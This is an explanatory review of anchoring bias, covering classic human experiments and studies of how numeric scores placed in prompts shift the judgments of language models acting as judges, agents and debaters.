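# Anchoring effects of numeric scores in the context of AI agents

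## What anchoring is and where agents meet numeric scores

Anchoring is the tendency of a person or system to shift a judgment toward a number seen beforehand. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, often using numbers irrelevant to the question. It now matters for AI systems too, because software often shows a language model a score just before the model makes its own judgment.

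Suppose a company uses a language model to grade draft answers from 0 to 5 and accepts any draft that scores at least 4.0. One draft gets 2.0, so the writer revises it and the software sends the new version to the grader. Besides the task and the revised answer, the grader's prompt now includes the attempt number, 2, and the line "Prior score: 2.0", which refers to the earlier draft. If the revision would have earned 4.2 without that line but earns 3.8 with it, the company rejects a good answer, and nobody can tell why from the score alone. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with and without this kind of information in the prompt, and seven gave reliably lower scores when it was included.

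Such a shift may not be a mistake. A score from a competent grader is evidence of a text's quality, and a text that earned 2.0 an hour ago may well still have problems. A score drawn at random looks the same on the page but provides no such evidence.

### Contexts, agents and model judges

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using only what it learned in training and its context. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI company Anthropic, defines context as the set of tokens the model receives when it generates output. The guide describes an agent as a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a search engine or a file reader. Each turn of the loop adds material to the context, including tool results and earlier messages. Some agents also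 save notes to a file and reload them later, or replace a long history with a summary. A score included in the notes or summary can therefore persist for hours after the step that produced it.

A model judge is a language model that scores or classifies the output of another model or of a person. The prompt can be very short. The English one in *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) contains an instruction to act as an impartial judge of correctness, completeness and quality and to return a single number within a given range, followed by the question, the candidate answer and sometimes a reference answer. A model judge called afresh with such a prompt has no memory of its last verdict, so an earlier score can affect the new one only if something has put it into the context.

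### How scores get into a context

An injected score is a confidence, risk, reward or evaluation number that software places in a model's context. A prior score, like the 2.0 above, is an injected score that the prompt presents as the result of an earlier evaluation of the same work.

Retry loops are the plainest way for numeric scores to enter an agent's context. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that gives the model the task again in every round, along with its earlier attempts and the reward each one earned. The reward is a number, labelled "Reward", that rates the attempt. It can come from a fixed rule, a separately trained scorer or the same model grading itself. In one version, the instructions alternate between telling the model to try something unlike its previous attempts and telling it to build on those with the highest rewards. Answers improved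 as the record grew, and performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards. The loop relies on scores to influence the model, so a blanket rule against scores in the context would break a method that works.

In other loops, a model receives its own earlier judgment as input. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), a model first rates how relevant a document is to a search query. It then sees that rating in a second prompt and reports, from 0 to 100, how confident it is that the rating was correct.

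Numbers reach agents less deliberately through metadata fields. The prior score in the opening case is in such a field, which workflow software keeps for its own purposes and passes along with everything else. Designers also add such fields on purpose. The access-control system in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) gives its model judge a list of tools with a fixed risk score for each. The judge prompt in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) includes reference answers, where they are available, with the scores that human annotators gave them. The prompt labels these scores "calibration anchors" because they are meant to show the judge how people use the scale.

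The third way scores reach agents is through messages from other agents, especially in multi-agent debate, where several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) has each debater state its confidence from 0 to 100, while *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10 and warns that models may report high confidence in wrong answers. Software can also compute the score. The method in *Hear Both Sides* (2026) takes the probability the model gave to each token of its answer, averages the negative logarithms, and adds the result to the end of the agents' prompts. A higher value means the model was less sure of its wording. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system that attaches the sender's uncertainty to every message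 so that the receiver can discount uncertain ones.

Giving an agent other agents' confidence scores can help. *DRILS* (2026), a system that works out which software requirements a change will affect, passes the confidence scores of several generator agents to a judge agent. The system performed slightly worse when the researchers removed those scores.

Tool outputs can also carry scores. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) labeled search results with a reliability of 0.10, 0.50 or 0.95 and instructed models to take the label into account. Gemma-4-31B adopted the returned information 66.4% of the time at 0.10 and 67.5% at 0.95. The label had almost no effect when it should have had a large one, which suggests that models do not always follow the numbers they are shown.

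Many of these numbers exist to help people decide which outputs to trust. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) examines a set-up in which the system acts on answers whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to review. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the same idea to panels of model judges, using a risk score for each decision to help choose which ones a human should check. The score is no longer needed for this purpose once the review starts, and if the software also displays it, it may influence the reviewer's judgment.

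### Anchors and controls

An anchor is a number that may shift a judgment toward itself when seen beforehand. The anchoring effect is this shift, compared with the same judgment made without the anchor or with a different one.

An anchor can be irrelevant to the question, like the output of a slot machine, or informative, like a competent reviewer's score, which carries some evidence about the answer. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models the same numbers under both descriptions, either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as coming from a reliable reference source. Each number was about one and a half times too high or too low, so a model that already knew the answer had good reason to ignore it under either description.

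A number can thus appear more or less informative than it is. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their prior scores at random, so they were irrelevant anchors, but the prompt presented them as real evaluations and the judges had no way to find out that they were random.

To attribute an effect to the number, an experimenter needs a matched control, which is a prompt identical to the test prompt except that the number is removed or replaced with neutral text. For the opening case, that could be the same two lines with "Prior score: not recorded". Deleting the whole block would change more than the number, because the grader would no longer learn that the answer is a revision. Kapetanovic and colleagues included a condition that mentioned the revision without a score. However, their scored version also added an attempt number, so, as they acknowledge, the difference between the two conditions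 does not isolate the effect of the score.

### The anchoring index

Shifts in percentages, prices and ratings are hard to compare directly, so researchers usually divide the shift in the estimates by the distance between the anchors. The measure goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first collected estimates from a group that saw no anchors, then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other participants. That way the anchors sat at comparable points for every question. *Fooling with facts* (2019) gives their formula as:

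anchoring index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors don't shift the estimates, an index of 1 means the estimates shift as far as the anchors do, and a negative index means the estimates shift in the opposite direction.

The best-known figures to try it on come from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1974 reported an experiment with a wheel of fortune and a question about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. (*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) later put the same question to language models.) The anchors were 10 and 65, and the median estimates were 25% and 45%:

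(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.36

The estimates moved a little over a third as far as the anchors.

Some studies compute the index differently. Jhang first takes natural logarithms of the estimates and the anchors, which suits quantities of very different sizes. For the wheel figures, this gives ln(45/25) ÷ ln(65/10), or about 0.31. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the absolute value, so an estimate that moves away from the anchor counts the same as one that moves toward it. An index of 0.3 may therefore mean slightly different things in different studies.

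### The index and the total score effect

The index compares two prompts that both contain a number, so it cannot measure the effect of anything they share. The total score effect includes the shared effects of the score information. It is the average judgment with the whole block of score information present minus the average judgment without it.

An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Two model judges grade the same ten answers, and both give every answer 3.0 when the prompt has no score block. They then grade all ten again with a prior score of 2.0 in the block, and once more with a prior score of 4.0.

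| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating with no score block | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rating with "Prior score: 2.0" | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rating with "Prior score: 4.0" | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Anchoring index | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total score effect | −0.5 | 0 |

Judge A marks every answer down by half a point when the block appears, whatever number is in it. The ratings are not moving toward the number, since a prior score of 4.0 lowered the rating from 3.0. Perhaps the word "revision" suggests a weak answer. The index is (2.5 − 2.5) ÷ (4.0 − 2.0) = 0, so someone who looked only at the index would conclude that the block was harmless. Judge B follows the number halfway in both directions, so its errors cancel in the average. The total score effect alone would therefore not reveal that every rating with a block is off by half a point.

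Judge A's pattern appears in real data. On one summarization task, Kapetanovic and colleagues added a warning to disregard the metadata. GPT-4.1's ratings then almost stopped varying with the prior score but stayed 0.457 points below its ratings without the metadata block. All the prior scores in that study were below the acceptance mark of 4.0. When all the anchors are low, a general penalty and a pull toward the number both lower ratings, so the two can't be distinguished from the total score effect.

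### Three readings of the evidence

Researchers disagree about why a language model's answer moves toward a number it has seen. Some think irrelevant numbers distort a model's judgment much as they distort a person's. Of the biases tested in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), anchoring was the only one on which models moved, on average, in the human direction. Others think the model is making sensible use of the information it has. The model in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ignored anchors when asked about facts it knew, but nearly repeated them when asked about invented quantities, for which the prompt gave no other information. Still others suspect that results may depend on details of wording and analysis, or that a model may take a number in the prompt as an instruction to use it. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 defensible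 variants of an anchoring test and got indices from below zero to above 1. If numbers distort judgment, even a number that the prompt labels as random should affect the answer. If models use numbers sensibly, the effect should shrink as the model knows more and grow with the reliability of the source. If test design explains most of the effect, it should appear or disappear when the wording changes but the evidence doesn't.

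## What experiments on people have shown

After people consider a number as a possible answer, their own estimate reliably moves toward it. The evidence for this effect is weaker when people know the number is random, and weaker still when the number is merely in view. An injected score can resemble any of these cases, depending on how the software presents it.

### Anchors that people compare with the answer

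For the United Nations question in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman spun the wheel of fortune in front of the participants. Each participant first said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it by moving up or down from that number. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is enough time for a few multiplications, and the first few give a larger number in the descending version. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently started from a partial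 result and adjusted it too little.

One question about the United Nations says little about how strong anchoring usually is, which is why Jacowitz and Kahneman calibrated their anchors. They gave 15 quantities to 156 students at Berkeley. For each quantity, the anchored groups said whether it was larger or smaller than the anchor, estimated it, and rated their confidence. For the length of the Mississippi River the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles. The median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 after the low one and 1,500 after the high one:

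(1,500 − 300) ÷ (2,000 − 70) = 1,200 ÷ 1,930 ≈ 0.62

Across the 15 quantities the anchoring index was about 0.49.

These results have replicated well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. They included four of the Jacowitz and Kahneman questions, about the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born per day in the United States. All four questions produced a statistically significant anchoring effect in every sample. The effect size, measured as Cohen's *d* (the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers), ranged from 1.17 for the distance to 2.42 for the births, compared with 0.93 in the original study.

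The value of *d* rises when individual answers are less scattered, so a larger *d* does not mean that people moved further. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the raw estimates and finds smaller shifts in the replication than in the original for all four questions. The original *d* of 0.93 was also an average over 15 questions and came from a different calculation.

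The replication also changed the task. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked whether the quantity was above or below the anchor, whereas Klein and colleagues told participants which it was. A true statement that Everest is higher than 2,000 feet rules out part of the range, so it is evidence, though not very useful. The study therefore confirms that people rely on a number offered to them as information, but it does not test irrelevant anchors.

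*The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest source, with 88,914 individual estimates by 21,359 people on 412 questions from 96 studies. The studies use explicitly random anchors, anchors without any explanation, anchors with some relevance to the question, and anchors that participants generate themselves. Effects did not differ between published and unpublished studies, or between studies with and without preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis, made before data collection), which counts against the suspicion that the effects come from journals selectively publishing chance results. The dataset only includes studies with at least two anchors, so it is better suited to calculating the anchoring index than to comparing answers given with and without an anchor.

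### Lawyers, dice and criminal sentences

Students guessing the length of a river have little at stake and no training for the task. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, instead gave legal professionals a case about a woman who had shoplifted from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Legal experts had helped write the case file, and participants also read the relevant parts of the penal code.

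*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. Participants were told the number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher demand chose higher sentences.

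Participants might not have believed the instructions, so in the other experiment junior lawyers threw dice to determine the demand and wrote it on the questionnaire themselves. The researchers had loaded the dice to produce a three or a nine. When asked, 79% of the lawyers said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, yet sentences were again higher after a nine. A chart in The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* shows averages of about 5 and 8. It labels them as years in prison and describes the dice throwers as judges, but Englich's account shows that the participants were junior lawyers and the sentences were months on probation. These rough averages give an anchoring index of about 0.4 or 0.5.

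The dice experiment is the most striking evidence that irrelevant numbers can act as anchors, but the number's label complicates it. The dice made the number uninformative, but the questionnaire still called it a prosecutor's demand, which lawyers habitually take into account. Similarly, a random prior score in a model judge's prompt carries no information but is still labeled as a score.

Other experiments took the anchor from more realistic sources than dice. A journalist asked some judges whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others the same about three years. A spectator in the courtroom shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!" The journalist's question and the spectator's shouts had effects similar to that of the random demands. The chapter *Anchoring effect* describes another experiment, in which judges with more than 15 years'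 experience considered a demand from someone without legal expertise. Raising the demand from 12 to 34 months lengthened the sentences by almost 8 months, an index of about 0.35.

Real court files show the same association between prosecutors' demands and judges' sentences. They are weaker evidence of anchoring, because prosecutors presumably ask for more in serious cases, which judges would punish more heavily anyway.

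### Numbers that are merely present

In all the experiments described so far, the number was a candidate answer to the question. Some researchers go further and claim that any nearby number, which they call an incidental anchor, can shift a judgment even if nobody mentions it. The blog Replication Index describes a study in which people saw a picture of a football player with 54 or 94 on his jersey and judged how likely he was to sack an opponent. Those who saw 94 gave higher likelihoods.

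Critcher and Gilovich (2008) asked 207 people to predict what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States. The average prediction was 58.1% when the phone was called P97 and 51.9% when it was called P17 (*d* = 0.30). *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the experiment with 6,826 people and got averages of 49.87% and 48.98%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero (*d* = 0.04). The original study had used paper questionnaires in case the number keys on a keyboard interfered, so 11 of the replication sites did too. Among the 1,112 participants at those sites, there was a tiny difference in the opposite direction.

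FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists two failed replications of the 2008 paper. The second, by Shanks and colleagues (2020), found no effect of incidental numbers on price estimates but a robust effect of ordinary anchors. They concluded that anchoring occurs only when people think explicitly about the number. FORRT also records a failure to replicate the effect of subliminal anchors, which appear too briefly for people to notice. Röseler and colleagues (2021) ran two large, preregistered replications and saw no sign of the effect.

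These failed replications matter for injected scores because software often puts a score in the prompt without asking the model to use it. An attempt number or a file size is much like the phone's name, and the human evidence gives little reason to expect it to shift a quality rating. "Prior score: 2.0" is a harder case. Nobody asks the grader to compare its rating with 2.0, but the number is on the same scale and concerns the same work, as the spectator's five years concerned the same defendant. The failed replications also cannot establish that models ignore stray numbers, because a person may never notice a number on a jersey, while a language model receives every token in its context.

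### Do people take the number as a hint?

One objection to much of this research is that participants are being reasonable. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a product costs more or less than $500 implies that $500 is a sensible figure. Participants may assume the same of an experimenter, so if the experimenter has chosen a wildly wrong number, the question misleads them. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes this in Bayesian terms, in which people combine new evidence with what they already know and give the evidence more weight when they know less. The replication by Klein and colleagues fits this account, since the effect was largest for daily births, about which most people know almost nothing, and smallest for the distance between two famous cities.

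That pattern is not conclusive, because uncertainty leaves more room for almost any kind of influence. Experiments using numbers that participants know to be random are a better test, but their results conflict. The essay reviews a series of experiments on prices that began with Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in 2003. They asked 55 business students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for each of six products, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more for every product. Bergman and colleagues (2010) got fairly similar results in Sweden.

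In two later experiments, the anchor came from dice thrown in front of the participants, and neither found an anchoring effect. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tested 79 students in Los Angeles, and Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) asked people about the price of a bottle of wine. Dice are more obviously random than a social security number, which would explain the difference if people in the original experiment had taken the digits as a hint about value. But both dice experiments asked for selling prices, while the original asked for buying prices, so the dice may not be the reason.

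When Chapman and Johnson (1999) asked their participants, about 34% said that their social security digits were informative and that the experimenters wanted the digits to influence them. The correlation between digits and answers was a quarter as strong in this group as among the rest. If participants had shown the effect because they took the digits as a hint, it should have been stronger in this group.

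The objection probably explains part of the large effects in studies with unexplained anchors, and nearly all of the effect when an experimenter presents the number as a fact. It is less able to explain the results from lawyers who threw the dice themselves, although about a fifth of them did not call the number irrelevant. Results for transparently random numbers are mixed, and small changes in procedure seem to determine whether an effect appears. The evidence that irrelevant numbers influence people is therefore weaker than the fame of the wheel experiment suggests, which weakens any claim that models respond to such numbers "just as people do".

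### Four accounts of how anchoring works

Röseler and colleagues note that researchers still have no generally accepted theory of anchoring. To see how the main accounts differ, take someone who believes the Mississippi is probably between 600 and 1,400 miles long.

**Insufficient adjustment** is Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation. A person starts at the anchor and adjusts until reaching a value that seems acceptable. Someone who starts at 2,000 miles stops at 1,400, and someone who starts at 70 miles stops at 600, so each estimate lands at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor. If this is right, people with less time should stop sooner and stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four studies with 898 people and found no effect of time. Another difficulty, raised by Englich, is that plausible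 anchors also affect estimates, even though someone who starts at an acceptable value such as 1,000 miles has no reason to adjust.

People may also stop adjusting from an anchor too soon because a large adjustment feels excessive. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) tested this in preregistered studies that used the last digit of each participant's phone number to vary how extreme an adjustment seemed. In one study, people who first considered whether the answer lay within a small distance of the anchor adjusted less than those who considered a large distance. Because the digit was plainly random, this is some of the better evidence that an irrelevant number can affect an estimate, although the digit was not the anchor itself and worked by changing how far people adjusted.

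**Selective recall**, which psychologists call selective accessibility, is the theory that the comparison question causes anchoring by affecting which facts people recall. To decide whether the river is longer than 2,000 miles, a person considers whether it might be about that long and recalls facts that fit a long river, such as that it crosses most of the country and passes through many states. Those facts are still fresh in mind when the person makes the estimate. A person who compares the river with 70 miles recalls different facts. The theory predicts that a number nobody considers as an answer will have no effect, which agrees with the failed replications of incidental anchoring. It also predicts that recalling facts that point away from the anchor should reduce its effect. But Harris and colleagues (2019) could not reproduce one of the theory's key results.

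Under **scale distortion**, the anchor changes what the numbers on the scale seem to mean but leaves the person's idea of the river unchanged. After the person thinks about 2,000 miles, 800 miles sounds short, so they need a bigger number to express the same impression of a fairly long river. The anchor should therefore not affect an answer on a different scale, such as the number of days a boat would need. It also should not matter if the person makes several other comparisons in miles before giving the estimate, because those would reset the scale. Under selective recall, the effect should survive those comparisons, because the facts about the river would still be fresh in the person's mind.

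Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018) propose in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that anchoring results from **rational saving of mental effort**. They also assume that people adjust step by step from the anchor, but treat stopping early as a sensible choice, because each step takes time and effort and removes less error than the one before.

If the anchor is 800 miles from the estimate a person would reach with unlimited thought, and each step of thinking halves the remaining gap, the gap shrinks to 400, 200, 100 and then 50 miles. If a step is worth the effort only when it removes at least 80 miles of error, the person takes three steps and stops with a gap of 100, because the fourth would remove only 50. When accuracy is three times as valuable, a step is worth taking if it removes at least 27 miles. The person then takes the fourth step but not the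 fifth, which would remove 25, and the gap falls to 50. On this account, some anchoring remains even when people balance accuracy against effort as well as possible. It should shrink when errors matter more and grow when thinking takes more effort.

An older idea, numeric priming, is that the number simply stays active in memory and influences the next answer. This account most naturally predicts incidental anchoring, so the failed replications are strong evidence against it. It also cannot explain Englich's report that the effect depends on whether the comparison and the estimate concern the same dimension, such as height.

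### What makes the effect weaker

Professional experience does not seem to reduce anchoring. In the sentencing studies, experienced judges shifted as much as junior lawyers and differed only in feeling more certain about the result. Knowing the answer does help, since someone who has learned the height of Everest does not need an anchor to estimate it, but a criminal sentence has no correct value to look up, and neither do many quality ratings. Even direct experience may give less protection than one would expect. In *What have I just done?*, anchors influenced people's judgments of their own recent behavior as much as their judgments of other people's.

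There is less evidence on incentives than the size of the literature suggests. In the Open Anchoring Quest data, only 694 of the 21,359 participants were paid for accurate estimates. Paying for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, but later work suggests that it does when people have generated the anchor themselves, and that anchoring also weakens when people know in which direction to adjust. For example, someone estimating the boiling point of water on a mountain may start from 100°C, the boiling point at sea level, and know to keep adjusting down. When the anchor is a number from a wheel, people may not know which way to adjust, so extra effort could move the estimate in either direction.

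Warning people about anchoring does little to reduce it. Wilson and colleagues (1996) showed people a high number and then asked them how many physicians were in the local phone book. They told some participants that such a number could contaminate their answer and that they should try to correct for it, but a warning of this kind doesn't indicate how much to correct. These participants still gave higher estimates than people who had seen no number.

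Absurd anchors shift estimates less relative to how extreme they are. In an experiment by Strack and Mussweiler (1997), one group considered whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and another whether he died before or after the age of 140. Their average estimates of his age at death were 50 and 67. The gap is large given that both anchors are impossible, but the anchoring index is only 17 ÷ 131, or about 0.13, compared with 0.49 for calibrated anchors. Making an anchor more believable can therefore increase its influence even when it is no more informative.

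The most dependable remedy so far is to "consider the opposite", which means looking for reasons why the anchor might be wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) took a used car to people in the motor trade, mentioned a high or low price and asked what the car was worth. The experimenter also told some of them that a friend thought the price was wrong, and asked for arguments against that price. Those experts' valuations depended less on the price they had heard, but the effect did not disappear. Selective recall explains this well, because the question prompts people to recall facts that the anchor had led them to overlook. It also explains why a general warning, which doesn't prompt them to recall any facts, has so little effect.

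In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analyzed more than 50,000 estimates and found no reliable way to measure individual susceptibility, so choosing people who resist anchors is not a practical alternative. A person who ignores the anchor on one question may follow it closely on the next.

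## The view that irrelevant numbers distort models' judgment

On the distortion view, language models regularly make the mistake of changing their answers in response to numbers that have no bearing on the question. For example, a model makes this mistake if it estimates a tower's height differently after reading how many notifications are on someone's phone, since that number is not evidence about the tower. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) starts from this view and then traces where the effect arises inside a model.

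The main argument for this view is that researchers have found the effect in almost every setting they have tested. Models from more than half a dozen developers shift their answers toward nearby numbers in factual estimates, forecasts and price negotiations. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) also suggest that models pick up human biases from the human-written text they learn from, which would plausibly explain the effect.

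### Early tests with facts and predictions

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of anchoring on OpenAI's GPT-3. They reused 14 of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions and put a true statement before each one, for example that the Mississippi is longer than 1,000 miles. The number in the statement was 20% or 50% above or below the true answer. With the 50% anchors, GPT-3's estimate moved toward the anchor on 12 of 28 prompts, moved away on 3 and stayed the same on 4. The other 9 answers were gibberish.

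Because the statements were true, it was reasonable for them to have some influence on GPT-3's estimates. But about two thirds of the revised estimates matched the anchor exactly, even though the statements ruled that value out, as when a river described as longer than 1,000 miles is estimated to be 1,000 miles long.

Jones and Steinhardt found something similar in Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Before each task, they placed a function that resembled a correct solution but had a few wrong lines. When the prompt also contained at least one line of the correct solution, 32% to 61% of Codex's programs included a loop from the faulty function. Models of that period thus tended to reuse whatever was in the prompt, and anchoring on numbers may have been only one case of this.

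In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from Play the Future, a game in which people predict everyday quantities such as stock prices, temperatures and flight times. Yasseri and Reher (2022) had asked people the same questions in *Fooled by facts*. Every prompt included a background fact. One version added a low number as a second hint, another added a high number, and each model answered each version 30 times.

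One question asked for Tesla's share price the following Tuesday. The background fact was last Tuesday's price at the same hour, $334.34, and the second hint was either that day's low of $326.00 or its high of $343.55. GPT-4's average answer was $4.20 higher after the high hint than after the low one. Dividing this difference in averages by the $17.55 between the hints gives an anchoring index of about 0.24. The other two models had almost the same index.

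Another question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The background fact was 68°F, the temperature a week earlier, and the second hint was a prediction of 60°F from "Tom" or 76°F from "Sally". Between the two versions, GPT-4's answers differed by 12.69 degrees and GPT-4o's by 15.33, which gives indices of 0.79 and 0.96. GPT-4o more or less adopted whichever prediction it was given. All three models' answers shifted in the expected direction on all 12 questions that used predictions as hints.

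Lou and Sun compared the answers after the low and high hints for 54 questions and three models. The answers moved against the hints in only 11 of the 162 comparisons, and 9 of those came from GPT-3.5. They conclude that the hints affected the stronger models more consistently, but a more consistent effect is not necessarily a larger one. On one question with hints 22 units apart, GPT-3.5's average answer shifted by 19.28, GPT-4's by 3.13 and GPT-4o's by 1.62. GPT-3.5's answers also varied much more from run to run, so chance could more easily reverse the direction. GPT-4's average index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people in *Fooled by facts*.

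For the remaining eight questions, the background fact was of little use. One question gave an online forum's number of subscribers and asked how many upvotes a post would get. Its second hint was the lowest or highest number of upvotes among the last ten posts. Answers to the eight questions varied widely, and the hints did not shift them in a consistent direction. Lou and Sun think random variation hid the effect. But a model with little other information should be easy to anchor, so the result is some evidence against the view that models simply follow the numbers they see.

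These experiments show that models respond to hints, but they are weaker evidence of distortion, because yesterday's share price and a named person's forecast are reasonable things to consider. The prompt also told the models to make an educated guess from the information provided. To distinguish distortion from sensible use of evidence, an experimenter needs to use numbers that carry no information about the answer.

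### Unrelated numbers

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, includes such numbers. The researchers built SynAnchors, a dataset of 100 questions. The language model DeepSeek-R1 drafted candidate questions from human examples, and people then filtered them and looked up the answers. Forty of the questions come with an unrelated number. This is one of them:

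| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Topic | Height |
| Subject | The Eiffel Tower's shrinkage in winter |
| Sentence containing the anchor | "The number of notifications on your phone: 514" |
| Question | "How much does the Eiffel Tower shrink in winter due to cold (cm)?" |
| True answer | 15 |

The model receives the sentence and the question together, with instructions to answer briefly and to give an estimate if it is unsure. It answers the question 100 times with the sentence and 100 times without it. The researchers pair these answers and calculate the relative change for each pair:

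relative change = |answer with the sentence − answer without it| ÷ answer without it

If a model's answer is 15 cm without the sentence and 20 cm with it, the relative change is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. In the study, a question counts as anchored when the average relative change is above 0.2 and the difference between the two sets of answers is statistically significant (*p* < 0.05).

The other 60 questions follow the two-step procedure that psychologists use with people. One is about how much water commercial avocado growing uses worldwide each year. The true figure is 6.9 billion cubic meters. The model first answers whether the amount is higher or lower than an anchor, which is 3.65 billion in one version and 10.85 billion in the other. It then gives its own estimate.

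For these questions, the researchers calculate the anchoring index from the median answers and ignore its sign. A question counts as anchored when the index is above 0.4 and the two sets of answers differ reliably. The avocado anchors are 7.2 billion cubic meters apart, so the medians must differ by more than 2.88 billion.

The table gives the results for all 11 models. The last two, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

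| Model | Two-step test: average index | Two-step test: questions anchored | Unrelated number: average relative change | Unrelated number: questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50.0% | 0.54 | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 47.7% | 0.62 | 67.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.59 | 58.6% | 0.30 | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3% | 0.23 | 35.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 0.23 | 34.2% |
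| Falcon3-7B | 0.39 | 38.5% | 0.33 | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 0.27 | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3% | 0.16 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 0.11 | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 33.3% | 0.08 | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 0.11 | 15.0% |

Every model was anchored on some questions of both kinds. The two-step indices are similar to the 0.4 to 0.6 range the researchers cite for people, except those of the reasoning models and GPT-4o, which are lower. The researchers conclude that anchoring is widespread and that reasoning reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

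The two tests gave rather different results for the stronger models. In the two-step test, even the reasoning models were anchored on about a third of the questions. With unrelated numbers, the share fell from more than 60% in the two smallest models to 5% (2 of 40 questions) in Qwen3-235B. A test at the 5% level would flag about two questions in 40 by chance, although also requiring a relative change above 0.2 should make such false positives rarer. Most of the evidence for anchoring in the strongest models therefore comes from the two-step test, where the anchor appears in a comparison question and a model could take it as a hint.

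The measure for unrelated numbers also has a weakness. It ignores direction, so a model that answers 10 cm after being shown 514 gets the same 0.33 as a model that answers 20 cm, even though the 10 cm answer moved away from the anchor. Random variation between answers also raises the figure. Small models tend to give more variable answers, so part of the difference between small and large models could be noise. The statistical test helps because it checks for a consistent difference, but that difference could still be in either direction.

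There is also no matched control, because the comparison prompt leaves out the whole sentence about notifications. An odd remark before the question might change a model's answer even if the remark contained no number. A comparison prompt with a sentence such as "There are some notifications on your phone" would have separated the effect of the number from the effect of the remark.

The percentages also depend on which questions the researchers chose. They looked for ones that the models probably could not answer from memory, such as how much the tower shrinks instead of how tall it is. SynAnchors is therefore useful for detecting anchoring, but its percentages don't measure how often anchoring happens with ordinary questions. Owusu and Feldman (2026) also report that irrelevant numbers shift the answers of Llama and Qwen models, and find that these shifts depend on how confident the model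 is.

### Shifts across the whole range of answers

An experiment that records only a model's answers can miss small anchoring effects. Before a language model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an anchor can change these probabilities without changing which answer is most likely.

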